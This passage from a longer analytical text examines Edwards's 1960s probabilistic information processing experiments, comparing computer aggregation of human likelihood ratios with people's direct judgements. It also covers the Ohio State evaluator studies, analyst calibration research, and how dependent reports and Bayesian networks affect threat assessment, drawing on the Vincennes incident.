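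If an estimator can see the running odds while entering a likelihood ratio, he can steer the result. Suppose the display shows odds of 4 to 1 for an attack, and a new report is three times as probable under an attack as under peace. The odds should rise to 12 to 1. An estimator who feels that 8 to 1 is high enough can stop the lever when the display reaches that figure, which enters a ratio of 2 instead of 3. He has then combined the evidence himself, and the ratio the computer uses reflects his conservatism as well as the strength of the report.

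The two groups agreed closely about which wars the evidence favoured, with a correlation of 0.907 between their final odds. But the regression slope was 0.647 in log odds, so a tenfold increase in the final odds without the running display corresponded to an increase of only about 4.4 times with it. Part of this gap is statistical, because two equally responsive groups with that correlation would give a slope of 0.907, not 1.

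The counts for individual students make the finding look fragile. The table shows how many of the 2,700 ratios each student supplied were beyond 1.4 in either direction.

| Display | Ratios beyond 1.4, student by student |
|---|---|
| Running odds | 2, 22, 28, 57, 157, 261 |
| Current report only | 18, 54, 100, 129, 210 |

Pairing each student who saw the running odds with each who did not gives 30 pairs, and the student without the odds gave more such ratios in only 17 of them. The figure of 261 came from an erratic student whose answers on the training scenario correlated at just 0.119 with his own earlier answers. He gave 113 ratios beyond 2.5, while the other five in his group gave 23 in total. Edwards correctly noted that leaving him out would widen the gap between the groups.

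The students' earlier experience is a harder problem. The three lowest counts with the running display all came from students who had spent the earlier experiment setting these levers to their overall odds. Only one student in the other group had that background, and his count was 129. The display may have revived the habit of setting overall odds, in which case it might affect people trained only on ratios less.

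Edwards concluded that designers should hide the running odds, but admitted that this might be hard to enforce. A watch team that has already labelled a contact "unknown, assumed enemy" can hardly hide the prevailing opinion from its own operators. Hiding the odds is also incompatible with the treatment of "some other major conflict", because an estimator cannot weight the conflicts inside that hypothesis without knowing how probable each has become. The advice is still sensible for specific hypotheses, but mainly because it is easy to understand how estimators could steer the odds if they saw them, since results from eleven students are weak evidence of how often this happens.

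### The workload

Each report needs one ratio fewer than there are hypotheses, so five hypotheses and 100 reports need 400 ratios, the figure Edwards gives. In the main 1966 experiment, each report stayed on the screen for at least a minute, and a session of 60 reports typically lasted 80 to 90 minutes. With five ratios per report, that is 16 to 18 seconds per ratio. At this pace, one person would need about two hours for 400 ratios.

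The pace was slow partly because students had to spend a minute on each report. They found this annoying, and Edwards thought 30 seconds or less would have been better. At 30 seconds per report, or six seconds per ratio, the 400 ratios would still take 40 minutes. That may be fast enough for a warning centre that follows a crisis for days, but a ship's crew with four minutes would need a faster method.

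The simplest approach is to divide the work among experts. One specialist could judge every radar report while another judges every intelligence report. Edwards also considered giving each expert one hypothesis and having him judge all the reports against it. But an expert who estimated only how probable each report was under a Russian attack would face the same difficulty that Edwards's team could not overcome with the cake. To avoid it, he would have to estimate the ratio of that probability to the report's probability in peacetime. Every specialist would then also be judging what happens in peacetime, and they might not agree. Edwards left the choice between these two ways of dividing the work to future experiments.

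Another possibility is to estimate ratios only for surprising reports. On average, 4,875 of each likelihood estimator's 5,400 ratios were within a factor of 1.1 of neutral, and only 49 were beyond a factor of 2.5. Nine-tenths of the work therefore seems to have been unnecessary, though these proportions depend on the experiment. Edwards's team had written deliberately inconclusive reports and had told the students that a ratio as large as 2 was rare.

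People may also disagree about which reports are worth judging. When Edwards compared the likelihood estimators with another group, he found that at least one student had given a ratio other than 1 to 1 on about 4,800 of the 5,400 judgements. A screener who drops the reports he finds neutral will therefore drop some that a colleague would have counted. He may also bias the total towards alarm, because routine reports are the most likely to favour peace slightly. If 54 of 60 reports each favour peace by a factor of 1.05, ignoring them discards combined evidence of about 14 to 1 for peace. It would be safer to give a quiet hour its own small ratio, judged beforehand.

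### Words instead of numbers

Edwards accepted any answer the computer could turn into a ratio, even if it wasn't a number, so an officer might press a button for "slightly", "clearly" or "much" more likely. American intelligence agencies already attach numerical ranges to words, although their words describe the probability of a hypothesis rather than the strength of a report. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) re-examined an experiment on how readers understand these terms. The original experimenters had found that readers' interpretations matched the standard much better when the range appeared in the text, as in "likely [55–80%]". Buttons for likelihood ratios should probably show their numbers too.

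Rounding to a few categories usually causes only modest errors. If the buttons stand for 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the officer always presses the nearest, no single ratio is wrong by more than a factor of about 1.4. Over ten reports, errors in both directions partly cancel, and the final odds will usually be within a factor of about two of what exact entries would give. But these buttons are too coarse for weak evidence. Just over half of the ratios in Edwards's experiment that were not close to neutral lay between 1.1 and 1.4, and an officer with these buttons would enter all of them as 1.

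### Ratios judged in advance

For a very short engagement, the most promising shortcut is to judge the ratios before it begins. Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965) came close to this in a simulation at Ohio State University, reported in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation*. Four evaluators watched the forces of an imaginary country, Aggressor, gather near its borders and judged which of eight strategies each build-up served. Intelligence officers described every build-up under 25 headings, which had 103 possible entries in total. One heading, for example, was the number of tactical air squadrons, which could be none, one, two or three. Once in each four-hour session, every evaluator estimated the probability of each entry under each strategy, which took 824 estimates.

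These were the single probabilities that Edwards's team had found impossible to estimate. They were manageable here because the reports came in fixed categories. The evaluators could also count how often each entry had accompanied each strategy, since they learned the true strategy behind six build-ups after every session. With a table of these probabilities, a computer can find the ratio for any pair of hypotheses by dividing one probability by another, so nobody has to estimate anything when a report arrives.

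The table also made evaluators consider information they would otherwise have neglected. After 28 sessions, two of the four still ignored at least eight of the 25 headings when they judged a build-up as a whole, but they had to give probabilities for every heading in the table. Until about the fifteenth of the 30 sessions, the computer, using the evaluators' tables, gave the true strategy a higher probability than the evaluators did in their overall judgements. After that, the two probabilities were similar. Experience apparently improved the evaluators' use of the evidence as a whole more than their tables.

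A ship could carry a table like this for reports such as "no answer to warnings" or "descending", and several officers could review it in port. The table would fail when a report's meaning depends on circumstances it leaves out. For example, silence on the distress frequency is weaker evidence of hostility if the pilot is busy talking to air traffic controllers. Adding an entry for each combination of circumstances would make the table grow quickly, and a navy has no set of solved cases like the 180 that Schum's evaluators learned from.

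### Degraded reports

Real reports are often vague as well as ambiguous. Schum and colleagues had their intelligence officers say how sure they were of what they had seen, for instance that a force had two air squadrons with probability 0.7. The computer found the probability of each strategy for every possible number of squadrons and averaged the results, using the officer's probabilities as weights:

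P(H|report) = Σₖ P(Dₖ) × P(H|Dₖ)

This separates the judgement of what is out there from the judgement of what it would mean, whereas an ordinary likelihood ratio combines the two. On the *Vincennes*, one person might have judged whether the Mode II signal came from this aircraft, while another judged what such a signal would imply.

In a second run of 30 sessions, the experimenters made the sensors worse in two stages. In the first, the descriptions became vague, so that a "2½-ton cargo truck" appeared only as a "self-propelled vehicle". In the second, the counts became unreliable too, so that 131 vehicles might appear as anything from 118 to 144. The average probability that the computer gave to the true strategy, using the evaluators' tables, fell from 0.56 with the best sensors to 0.51 and 0.52 with the two worse ones. Guessing among the eight strategies would average 0.125, so the poor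 reports were still quite informative. The experimenters changed the relationships between forces and strategies at each stage and always ran the stages in the same order, so the sensors may not account for the whole decline.

### Studies of intelligence analysts

Nearly all of these estimators were students. Professional analysts have more practice with real evidence, but their probabilities can also be incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability. An analyst might, for example, give an attack a 40 per cent chance and no attack a 70 per cent chance. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) tested 43 analysts on comparable sets of problems before and immediately after brief instruction in how to represent and combine information. After the instruction, their answers were more coherent and closer to those given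 by Bayes's theorem. This is encouraging about training, but it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts. The problems also supplied the statistical information, which estimators in a PIP have to provide themselves. Mandel noted that few behavioural studies of analysts' judgement existed.

Incoherent answers can also be repaired afterwards. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* describes a method called coherentization, which adjusts a person's probabilities until they follow the rules of probability, and cites work by Karvetski and colleagues in which this made the probabilities more accurate. Giving some people's answers more weight than others' improved the combined judgement further. Researchers have disagreed about whether coherent people are generally more accurate. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and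 colleagues, 2022) compared poker novices, occasional players and experts, and found that more coherent groups and individuals were also more accurate.

Edwards's procedure did not allow such a check, because the five ratios he collected for each report could not contradict one another. Asking for all fifteen possible ratios would expose contradictions. A computer could then find the consistent set of ratios that best fits the fifteen answers in log odds. If the errors in the answers are independent and equally large, each fitted ratio has a third of the error variance of a single answer. Collecting fifteen ratios instead of five triples the work, so it suits a table that officers prepare in advance much better than a report that has just arrived.

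A likelihood ratio also requires the estimator to consider a report under two hypotheses. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* found that most of the Dutch analysts in the study weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis and considered how credible it was, despite analysts' reputation for looking only for evidence that supports the hypothesis they favour. Those who relied only on supporting evidence, or only on contrary evidence, were less sensitive to credibility. People who already weigh evidence on both sides may find likelihood ratios fairly natural.

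Recalibration, which adjusts the size of someone's probabilities to match how often they prove right, would do a different job in a PIP from the one it does for a single judgement. In an experiment that *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* describes, people judged whether images showed a certain kind of cell. The experimenters rescaled each person's probabilities, which greatly improved calibration but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.2 per cent compared with 68.7 per cent before. Someone who only has to say "yes" or "no" gains little from such a correction. A PIP adds up the strength of many answers, so it matters whether an estimator says 2 when he should say 3. The correction might take this form:

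log corrected L = a + b × log estimated L

Here b corrects ratios that are consistently too weak or too strong, and a corrects a constant bias towards one hypothesis. The bias is the more dangerous error over a long series, as it was for Phillips's editors. Finding a and b, like correcting a commander's overall estimate, requires many cases where the truth eventually becomes known. Exercises can supply these for common kinds of contact, but the values would apply to a real attack only if officers judged its reports as they judged those in the exercises.

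## Machine aggregation tested against human aggregation

Edwards built his simulated warning centre mainly to find out whether a computer would combine reports better than people do. The students who estimated likelihood ratios were one of four groups. The other three read the same reports but combined them in their heads, and each group gave its answers in a different form.

### Four ways of combining the same reports

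Edwards recruited 75 male students with good grades, taught them the history of the invented world, and kept the 36 who scored highest in a difficult two-hour examination. Three groups had ten students each and the fourth had six. Two of the likelihood estimators later dropped out, leaving eight in that group and 34 students overall. The experiment used 18 scenarios of 60 reports each. Every scenario began with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace against each of the five forms of war. After each report, the student gave five answers, each comparing one form of war with peace.

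| System | What the student gave | Who combined the reports | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | How many times more probable the report was under war than under peace, or the reverse | Computer | Levers and screen |
| POP | The current odds of war against peace | Student | Levers and screen |
| PEP | A fair price for insurance against the war | Student | Paper |
| PUP | The current probability of the war | Student | Paper |

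The POP students left their levers in place after each report and moved them up or down for the next one. Edwards taught them that a report strong enough to change the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 should also change them from 100:1 to 200:1, which was the same distance on the logarithmic scale. A student who moved the lever a distance that matched each report's strength would therefore have followed Bayes's theorem without doing any arithmetic. Edwards admitted that this made POP rather like PIP, but he saw no other reasonable way to run it, because students would otherwise have remembered or written down their last answer.

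PEP was Edwards's attempt to imitate existing practice, in which a commander looks at the data and decides what to do. Designing it took almost six months of preliminary trials. Edwards first planned to have students choose between acts and to infer their probabilities from the choices. He dropped this plan after calculating that each student would have to rank several hundred bets to reveal six probabilities with acceptable accuracy. Instead, he told the students that any war would cost them 100 units and that peace would cost nothing. They then named a fair price for an insurance policy that would pay 100 units if a particular war broke out. If that war and peace are the only possibilities, the fair price is 100 times the probability of war, so a price of 20 means odds of 4 to 1 for peace.

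The PUP students gave the same number but thought of it as a probability instead of a price. Edwards added this group almost as an afterthought, for comparison with PEP.

### How far the odds moved

The groups largely agreed on which wars the evidence favoured. Across the scenarios, the final log odds from PIP correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with those from the other systems. But the sizes of the odds differed greatly. Edwards fitted a straight line to each comparison and used it to calculate the odds the other groups would give when PIP gave particular odds.

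| PIP | POP | PEP | PUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99:1 for war | 4.0:1 for war | 1.9:1 for war | 4.6:1 for war |
| 19:1 for war | 2.0:1 for war | 1.2:1 for war | 2.4:1 for war |
| Even | 1.7:1 for peace | 1.9:1 for peace | 1.3:1 for peace |
| 19:1 for peace | 6.0:1 for peace | 4.2:1 for peace | 4.0:1 for peace |
| 99:1 for peace | 11.9:1 for peace | 6.6:1 for peace | 7.7:1 for peace |

In the first row, PIP gives war a probability of 99 per cent, while the other systems give it between 66 and 82 per cent. A commander would probably treat these as different situations. But the figures in the first two rows seem to come from extending the lines beyond the data, because the last mark on the PIP scale in Edwards's plots is 10 to 1 for war.

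PIP's lead came from a small number of reports. On average, about 105 of a PIP student's 5,400 ratios were greater than 2 to 1 in either direction. The other groups' answers implied only 16 such ratios for POP, 14 for PUP and 10 for PEP. All the groups treated most reports as neutral, but the PIP students were more willing to treat a report as informative.

The other groups probably moved less because people hold back when revising a total, whether they can see it or have to remember it. The test with the running display supports this, since likelihood estimators who could see the current odds also gave less extreme results. Poor arithmetic does not explain the difference, because the POP students had levers that did the multiplication for them, and the PUP students, who worked on paper, did almost as well.

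PIP's estimates also leaned towards peace. In scenarios that left the POP students at their starting odds of 5 to 1 for peace, PIP typically ended at 12.4 to 1. A bias of only 1.5 per cent per report would produce this difference over 60 reports. The difference could matter to a command that goes on alert at a low probability of war. According to the fitted line, evidence that left POP at 4 to 1 for peace left PIP at about 7 to 1. If the command went on alert when the chance of war reached one in five, POP would trigger the alert and PIP would not. PIP gave the higher probability of war only when the evidence took the odds closer to even.

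### The claim of a fourfold gain

Edwards summarised the differences as "efficiency". He took the slope of each fitted line, which shows how far another system's log odds moved for each unit that PIP's moved, and calculated the percentage by which it would have to rise to reach one. PIP was about 2.4 times as efficient as POP (slope 0.422), 2.6 times as efficient as PUP (0.388) and 3.7 times as efficient as PEP (0.273).

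Edwards's report describes PIP's advantage over PEP in three different ways. PIP is "four times" as efficient in the abstract, "five times" in the introduction, and "close to 400 percent more efficient" in the discussion of the results. Only "four times" is a fair rounding of 3.7. By his own definition, PIP was 266 per cent more efficient. He may have confused "nearly 400 per cent as efficient" with "nearly 400 per cent more efficient", which would mean almost five times as efficient.

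Even 3.7 is generous, because the slope depends on how closely the two systems agree as well as on how strongly each responds:

slope = correlation × (spread of the other system's log odds / spread of PIP's log odds)

Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the spreads, which doesn't depend on which system is on which axis. On this measure, PIP's log odds varied 3.1 times as much as PEP's, 2.3 times as much as PUP's and 2.1 times as much as POP's.

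The computer does not account for all of the gap between PIP and PEP. Students in PEP and PUP estimated the same quantity, with nearly the same training and the same pencil and paper, yet PEP's log odds varied only about 72 per cent as much as PUP's. Calling the number an insurance price apparently made people more cautious. Pricing insurance policies is also a doubtful model of what a commander does. POP provides the better test of aggregation, because its students used the same levers and screen as the PIP students. PIP's advantage over POP was roughly two to one, still far more than the 10 or 20 per cent the experimenters had hoped for.

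### Extreme odds and accurate odds

These figures measure how strongly each system responded to the reports, not how accurate it was. The wars were imaginary and the experimenters had written the reports, so there was no correct probability to compare with the answers. All four groups tended to favour the hypothesis the experimenters meant each scenario to support, but nobody could say whether the evidence justified odds of 4 to 1 or 99 to 1.

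If a programmer changed the PIP computer to square every likelihood ratio it received, PIP would appear twice as efficient, although its operators would know no more about the enemy. A system that exaggerates will always do well on this measure if it exaggerates in the direction everyone agrees on.

PIP's odds may nevertheless have been closer to the truth, since people who state overall odds are usually too cautious. But Edwards's reports were mostly weak evidence, and the poker-chip students had overreacted to evidence of that kind, so PIP's stronger response could instead have been an error.

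Edwards relied on Phillips's experiment with newspaper editors to fill this gap because the correct odds were known there. His abstract calls PIP "far superior" in that experiment but does not mention how much the result depended on Phillips's correction of the editors' bias.

### Bomb bursts with a known target

Kaplan and Newman gave students a bombing problem with a right answer. The enemy had dropped one bomb on each of 40 map squares, always aiming at the same type of target, and the bombs missed by random distances. In the easiest version, half the bombs would fall within 10 miles of the target, and in the harder versions, within 15 or 20 miles. Eighteen students worked with the same maps in two conditions. In one, they directly estimated how probable each type of target was. In the other, they estimated how probable each burst was given each type of target, as in a PIP.

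Edwards's team had found it impossible to estimate the probability of a single report, but Kaplan and Newman's question was easier. They took the correct answer to be the chance that a bomb would land at least as far from its target as the observed bomb did. They assumed bell-shaped, circular errors, for which these chances have the same ratios as the probabilities of the exact location, so the computer could use them in Bayes's theorem.

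In all but one version of the task, the computer reached higher probabilities for the true target than the students' direct estimates did, and reached them sooner. Larger bombing errors made the direct estimates worse but seemed to have no effect on the computer's results.

Both methods gave the highest probability to the right type of target, so the computer increased confidence in the answer without changing it. Its speed could still have been valuable, because a commander waiting for a certain level of confidence could have acted after fewer bombs.

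Two features of the experiment exaggerated the difference. The students did not have to make their three direct estimates add up to one, so a program rescaled them. Someone who gave 0.7 to military targets and 0.3 to each of the other two would end up with 0.54 for military targets. Kaplan and Newman acknowledged that this rescaling largely caused the low direct estimates. They also noticed students who said they were "quite sure" of the target and then wrote down 0.6 or 0.7.

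Schum and colleagues also objected that the instructions hardly encouraged students to build up their direct estimates from one bomb to the next. They quoted a line telling students they could look back at their earlier answers if they wished. The criticism is a little unfair, because the instructions also told students to use whatever experience they had gained. But a student who judged each burst largely on its own would look conservative next to a computer that used all of them.

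The evidence was also unusually strong. Within the first few bombs, one burst could make the true type of target 60 to 90 times as probable as another. With the correct probabilities, the computer needed only two bombs to reach its maximum of 0.98 in the easier versions and four in the hardest. Kaplan and Newman concluded that it mattered little whether people's estimates were too high or too low, as long as their ratios favoured the correct hypothesis. That is reasonable for 40 bombs, because even a ratio of 1.1 in the right direction grows to 45 to 1 if it occurs 40 times. Over four reports it reaches less than 1.5 to 1, so a ship's watch would need ratios of about the right size as well as the right direction.

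Kaplan and Newman then worked with Sarah Lichtenstein on a more complicated version of the task. According to Edwards's report, the bombing model became so complex that the students apparently replaced it with a simpler one of their own. The computer's probabilities were slightly worse than the students' direct estimates. One would expect this if people misunderstand how the evidence is produced, because the computer combines whatever judgements it is given, including mistaken ones. If the students did switch models, the result is also hard to interpret, because the experimenters were scoring their answers against a model they weren't using.

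### Experienced evaluators at Ohio State

The students in these experiments were new to their tasks, whereas a real watch officer may have years of practice. The Ohio State simulation with eight possible strategies and 25 headings is better evidence about practiced operators because the same people worked at it for months and regularly learned the correct answers.

Its predecessors had already produced conflicting results. In one, Schum and colleagues reported, the computer clearly outperformed the head of an eight-man evaluation team, who had the same table of probabilities. In the next, the person's estimates were almost exactly as accurate as the computer's and became slightly better over 240 cases. That evaluator had also begun cautiously and ended by giving very high probabilities, but this pattern comes from only one man.

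The new experiments used four evaluators. In the first, each judged 179 build-ups that counted towards the results, making 716 judgements. The strategy they considered most probable was correct 339 times, or 47 per cent. When the computer used their probability tables, its first choice was correct 387 times, or 54 per cent. Guessing would have been correct about 90 times. The computer did better than three of the four evaluators, and the difference was statistically significant.

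The computer and the evaluators did not differ significantly on the other measure, the average probability given to the true strategy. Schum and colleagues suggested that the evaluators had learned to overstate their confidence because they faced no penalty for being wrong, and because it was easier to write 1.0 beside one strategy than to divide the probability carefully among eight.

The measure itself encouraged this. Suppose someone believes that three strategies have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that these are correct. If he reports them honestly, the average probability he gives to the truth is

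0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

A person who assigns all the probability to the first strategy is right six times out of ten, and his average rises to 0.60. But he has learned nothing, and four times in ten he has assigned zero probability to the true strategy. In air defence, the same habit would lead him to treat a doubtful identification as certain. A computer that applies Bayes's theorem never inflates its probabilities in this way.

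The evaluators picked the few headings that best separated the strategies, used those to rule some strategies out, and shared the probability among the rest. None of them worked through the headings one by one, the way the computer did. One man often gave about 0.5 to each of two strategies, and another often split the probability among three. The two best evaluators used more of the headings, and their answers followed much the same pattern as the computer's.

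The evaluators caught up with the computer about halfway through the experiment, but feedback may have helped them. At the start of each session, they could compare their answers from the previous session with the computer's and with the truth. If they improved partly by imitating the computer, the experiment is also evidence that a PIP would be useful for training, even in a service that did not want to rely on one in combat. The reports also became slightly more accurate as the experiment went on, which would have helped both the evaluators and the computer.

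In the second experiment, the sensors became worse in two stages of 240 judgements each. Schum and colleagues expected people to fall further behind the computer as the evidence became vaguer.

| Sensors | Evaluators' first choice correct | Computer's first choice correct | Evaluators' average probability for the truth | Computer's average probability for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 149 | 139 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
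| Vague descriptions | 136 | 125 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Vague descriptions and unreliable counts | 121 | 136 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The evaluators' first choice was correct 406 times in total, and the computer's 400 times. The computer did better only with the worst sensors. The experimenters had predicted this pattern, but the change in average probabilities from one stage to the next was too small to be statistically reliable. Overall, the evaluators gave the correct answer a higher average probability than the computer did, though some of that lead probably came from overstating their probabilities.

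Three of these four evaluators had taken part in the first experiment, where they took about fifteen sessions to match the computer. This time they matched it within ten, although the relationships between forces and strategies changed at every stage. They had apparently acquired a general skill in reading this kind of evidence.

According to Edwards's report, the Ohio State work found that the computer gave higher odds to the correct hypothesis than people did. The figures in the table are less favourable to the computer. Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1966), reporting three of their Ohio State experiments in *Research on a Simulated Bayesian Information-Processing System*, were more cautious than Edwards and concluded only that the results encouraged further research on automating the choice of hypothesis.

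### Nurses and clinicians

Few of the early tests asked people to judge evidence from their own profession. Edwards's report describes one that did, Schneider's 1965 study of nurses. The nurses received signs, symptoms and other information about a patient who had had an operation. For each item they estimated a likelihood ratio between two possible conditions, and then the probability of each condition. Multiplying their ratios gave considerably higher odds than their probabilities implied. Professional experience evidently did not eliminate the difference between the two methods. But Schneider did not compare the answers with the patients' true conditions, so the nurses' caution may have been justified.

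Psychologists had collected much better evidence on accuracy in a separate debate about whether clinicians or statistical formulas made better predictions about people. In 1954 Paul Meehl found 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the clinician. Jack Sawyer later reviewed 40 studies, separating how information was collected from how it was combined, and found that mechanical methods still generally did better. He suggested that clinicians might be more useful as sensitive measuring instruments than as combiners of data. Edwards gave his likelihood estimators a similar role.

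The clinical studies strongly support combining evidence by formula where there are many past cases. Such a formula takes its weights from the outcomes of those cases, whereas a PIP takes them from people's judgement. The studies therefore support Edwards's division of labour in principle, but they do not show that it works when the weights are opinions.

### Obstacles to adoption

The *Vincennes* had no PIP in 1988, although Edwards had proposed the design a quarter-century earlier. Reports from the 1960s cannot explain the services' later choices, but they do show what was missing from the case for installing a PIP. Edwards had planned a longer research programme than he could carry out, and some of its experiments were unfinished when the contract ended. He also knew of two groups working on anti-submarine warfare whose results were "highly favorable" to Bayesian systems, but the details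 were classified, so outside researchers could not check them.

A command would have wanted to know how the system handled reports that looked like the start of an attack, and Edwards had meant to include them. In preliminary trials, the radar sometimes showed an object that looked very much like a missile headed for an area centred on New York. The students could not accept that the next intelligence report did not mention the city's destruction, so Edwards removed these events from the experiment. He conceded that he knew little about how the four systems would compare when the evidence was strong. Kaplan and Newman did test strong evidence, but only in an exercise with three hypotheses and no surprises.

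Real crises also develop from one event to the next. Edwards's team deliberately chose reports that had little to do with one another, and the students found this unnatural. Edwards called it "by far the least realistic feature" of the experiment and accepted that it might have favoured PIP, which treats each report separately. He expected PIP to keep its lead, though perhaps a smaller one, in a story that unfolded gradually.

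There was no settled procedure for an event that nobody had listed as a hypothesis. If the evidence pointed to "some other major conflict", Edwards thought that someone would have to divide that hypothesis into specific wars and process the reports again. He had listed among the conveniences of Bayes's theorem that a computer can discard each report after using it, but in this case the operators would need to keep every report and estimate new ratios for all of them during the crisis.

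When Edwards moved students from the other groups to estimating likelihood ratios, they learned the new task easily, because most of their earlier training had been about the situation and the sensors. An officer who already knew his radar and his adversary would presumably need training only in estimating the ratios.

However, the potential gain for such an officer was uncertain. PIP's largest advantages came from tests on students who got no feedback on whether they were right, and the Ohio State evaluators, who did get feedback, caught up with the computer. A command with experienced staff could reasonably question whether it needed a computer and a team of likelihood estimators to match what its officers already did. It might also have used POP, in which a person gives one running judgement on a logarithmic scale and no likelihood estimators are needed. The counterargument is that officers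 get the kind of practice the evaluators had only during exercises. They can learn to recognise routine traffic on the job, but hardly anyone has seen enough real attacks to learn from them.

None of these experiments measured performance against a deadline. Schum and colleagues did not emphasise speed in their first experiment, and Kaplan and Newman let their students work through the maps at their own pace. A navy therefore could not learn from the results whether a crew with three minutes would get better estimates of the odds from a PIP or from the captain's judgement.

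## Where machine aggregation goes wrong

A computer multiplies likelihood ratios without arithmetic mistakes, but the product is correct only if, among other conditions, no report repeats another and the list of hypotheses includes the true explanation. These conditions often fail in military reporting, and an enemy may violate them on purpose.

### Dependent reports

Suppose an operator reports that an aircraft is turning towards the ship, and that this report is four times as probable from a fighter as from an airliner. A second operator reports the same turn. If the two reports are conditionally independent, they multiply the odds of a fighter by 16. If the second operator only read the same radar track off the same screen, his report adds nothing and the correct factor is 4. A computer that receives a ratio of 4 twice will multiply the odds by 16 in both cases.

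The correct calculation judges the second report in the light of the first:

P(D₁, D₂|A) / P(D₁, D₂|B) = [P(D₁|A) / P(D₁|B)] × [P(D₂|A, D₁) / P(D₂|B, D₁)]

Here P(D₂|A, D₁) is the probability of the second report if A is true and the first report has already arrived. If the second report is certain to repeat the first, its probability is 1 under both hypotheses, so the last bracket is also 1.

Often nobody knows whether a report is a repetition. Say that a fighter produces the report with probability 0.8 and an airliner with probability 0.2, and that the second operator copies the first with probability c. The second report's ratio is then

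[c + 0.8(1 − c)] / [c + 0.2(1 − c)]

If there is an even chance that the second report copies the first (c = 0.5), the second report's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the pair's is 4 × 1.5 = 6. That chance of copying removes most of the second report's value, so averaging 4 (certain copying) and 16 (independent reports) to get 10 would overstate the evidence.

The error grows quickly as more people agree. In the invented figures for Flight 655, the call of "descending" had a likelihood ratio of 6 and raised the odds that the aircraft was a fighter to 9 to 1. If a computer had also counted the agreement of three more members of the watch, at 6 each, it would have shown odds of 1,944 to 1, even if all four people were repeating one mistake.

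Reports can occur together without being dependent in this sense. Edwards gave the example of the Russian army cancelling all furloughs while Russia recalls its diplomats from the United States. Both are more likely before a war, but if we assume a war is coming, neither makes the other more probable, so the computer can safely multiply their ratios. Dependence can also make the combined evidence stronger than the product of the ratios. In his murder case, the suspect is left-handed and the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. These facts are weak evidence separately but much stronger together, because left-handed people find it easier to strike from the left.

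Edwards thought that designers could often ignore dependence, especially with technical sensors such as early-warning radars. That is reasonable for errors that vary at random from one radar sweep to the next. But a software fault may produce the same false return on every sweep, so twenty such returns provide no more evidence than one.

He expected people to make the correction by judgement where it mattered. An experiment by Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), suggests that people don't make it unless they are asked the right question. Twenty people judged the evidence in a made-up court case. At four points, two witnesses who seemed about equally credible said the same thing. When participants estimated a single likelihood ratio for each witness's testimony, they gave the second witness almost the same weight as the first.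 The slopes relating the two weights ran from 0.84 to 1.16, where 1 means equal weight. When they instead estimated the separate probabilities that make up each ratio, and a formula combined them, the slopes fell to between 0.17 and 0.66. Equal weight would have been roughly right only if the participants had hardly believed either witness.

This is a problem for the PIP because it collects one ratio per report, which is how the participants double-counted evidence. The computer then multiplies the duplicate into the odds. A partial remedy is to show estimators the earlier reports from the same source, but not the running odds, and ask what the new report adds. This requires the system to keep old reports instead of discarding each one after use. A cruder remedy is to count everything from one source as a single item, which loses some evidence but prevents repeated reports from one faulty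 screen from producing near certainty.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network handles dependence more systematically. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain event or report and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

For the calls of "descending", one arrow would run from the type of aircraft to its actual motion, and further arrows from the motion to each operator's call. Suppose a fighter would be descending with probability 0.6 and an airliner with probability 0.1. Each operator calls "descending" with probability 0.9 if the aircraft is descending and 0.1 if it is not, and their mistakes are independent. The probabilities of n such calls are

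P(n calls|fighter) = 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.1ⁿ

P(n calls|airliner) = 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ

| Operators who call "descending" | Ratio from the network | Ratio from simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 33 |
| 10 | 6.0 | about 120,000 |

Agreement among any number of operators can establish only that the aircraft is descending, and a descent has a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1. If the operators all read the same screen, their mistakes are not independent, so the network needs another node for the screen.

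In *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues describe Bayesian networks, which date from the mid-1980s, as the main technique in the literature for assessing threats. They also explain that the calculation can become unmanageable because n variables that can each take m values have mⁿ combinations. One two-way hypothesis and sixteen yes-or-no reports, for example, have 131,072. Algorithms can get exactly the same answer as the full calculation without working through every combination, by dealing with a few connected nodes at a time.

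The work people must do to specify the network is harder to remove. If each of the sixteen reports depends on the hypothesis and at most two other yes-or-no nodes, its table needs no more than eight probabilities, and the whole network needs about 130. A report that depends on ten such nodes needs 1,024. Somebody must also decide where the arrows go, and leaving one out brings back the double counting. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper from the US Army's behavioural research institute, found no formal procedure for building such structures and called building them difficult and time-consuming. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, argued that a Bayesian analysis of a whole legal case is not feasible, partly because the numbers are hard to assign. A navy is better placed than a court, since it can build a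 network in peacetime and use it for many contacts. Johnson and Halpin expected a structure to carry over from one scenario to another, even if the details had to change.

### Unreliable sources

To allow for false reports, one has to separate an event from the report of it. Let D be the event, such as an aircraft sending a Mode II code, and D* an operator's report of it. Let h be the probability of the report when the event has happened, and f the probability of the same report when it has not. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gives the probability of the report under a hypothesis H as

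P(D*|H) = h × P(D|H) + f × [1 − P(D|H)]

Writing this for hypotheses A and B and dividing gives the report's likelihood ratio. As long as h is greater than f, it simplifies to

L* = [P(D|A) + r] / [P(D|B) + r], where r = f / (h − f)

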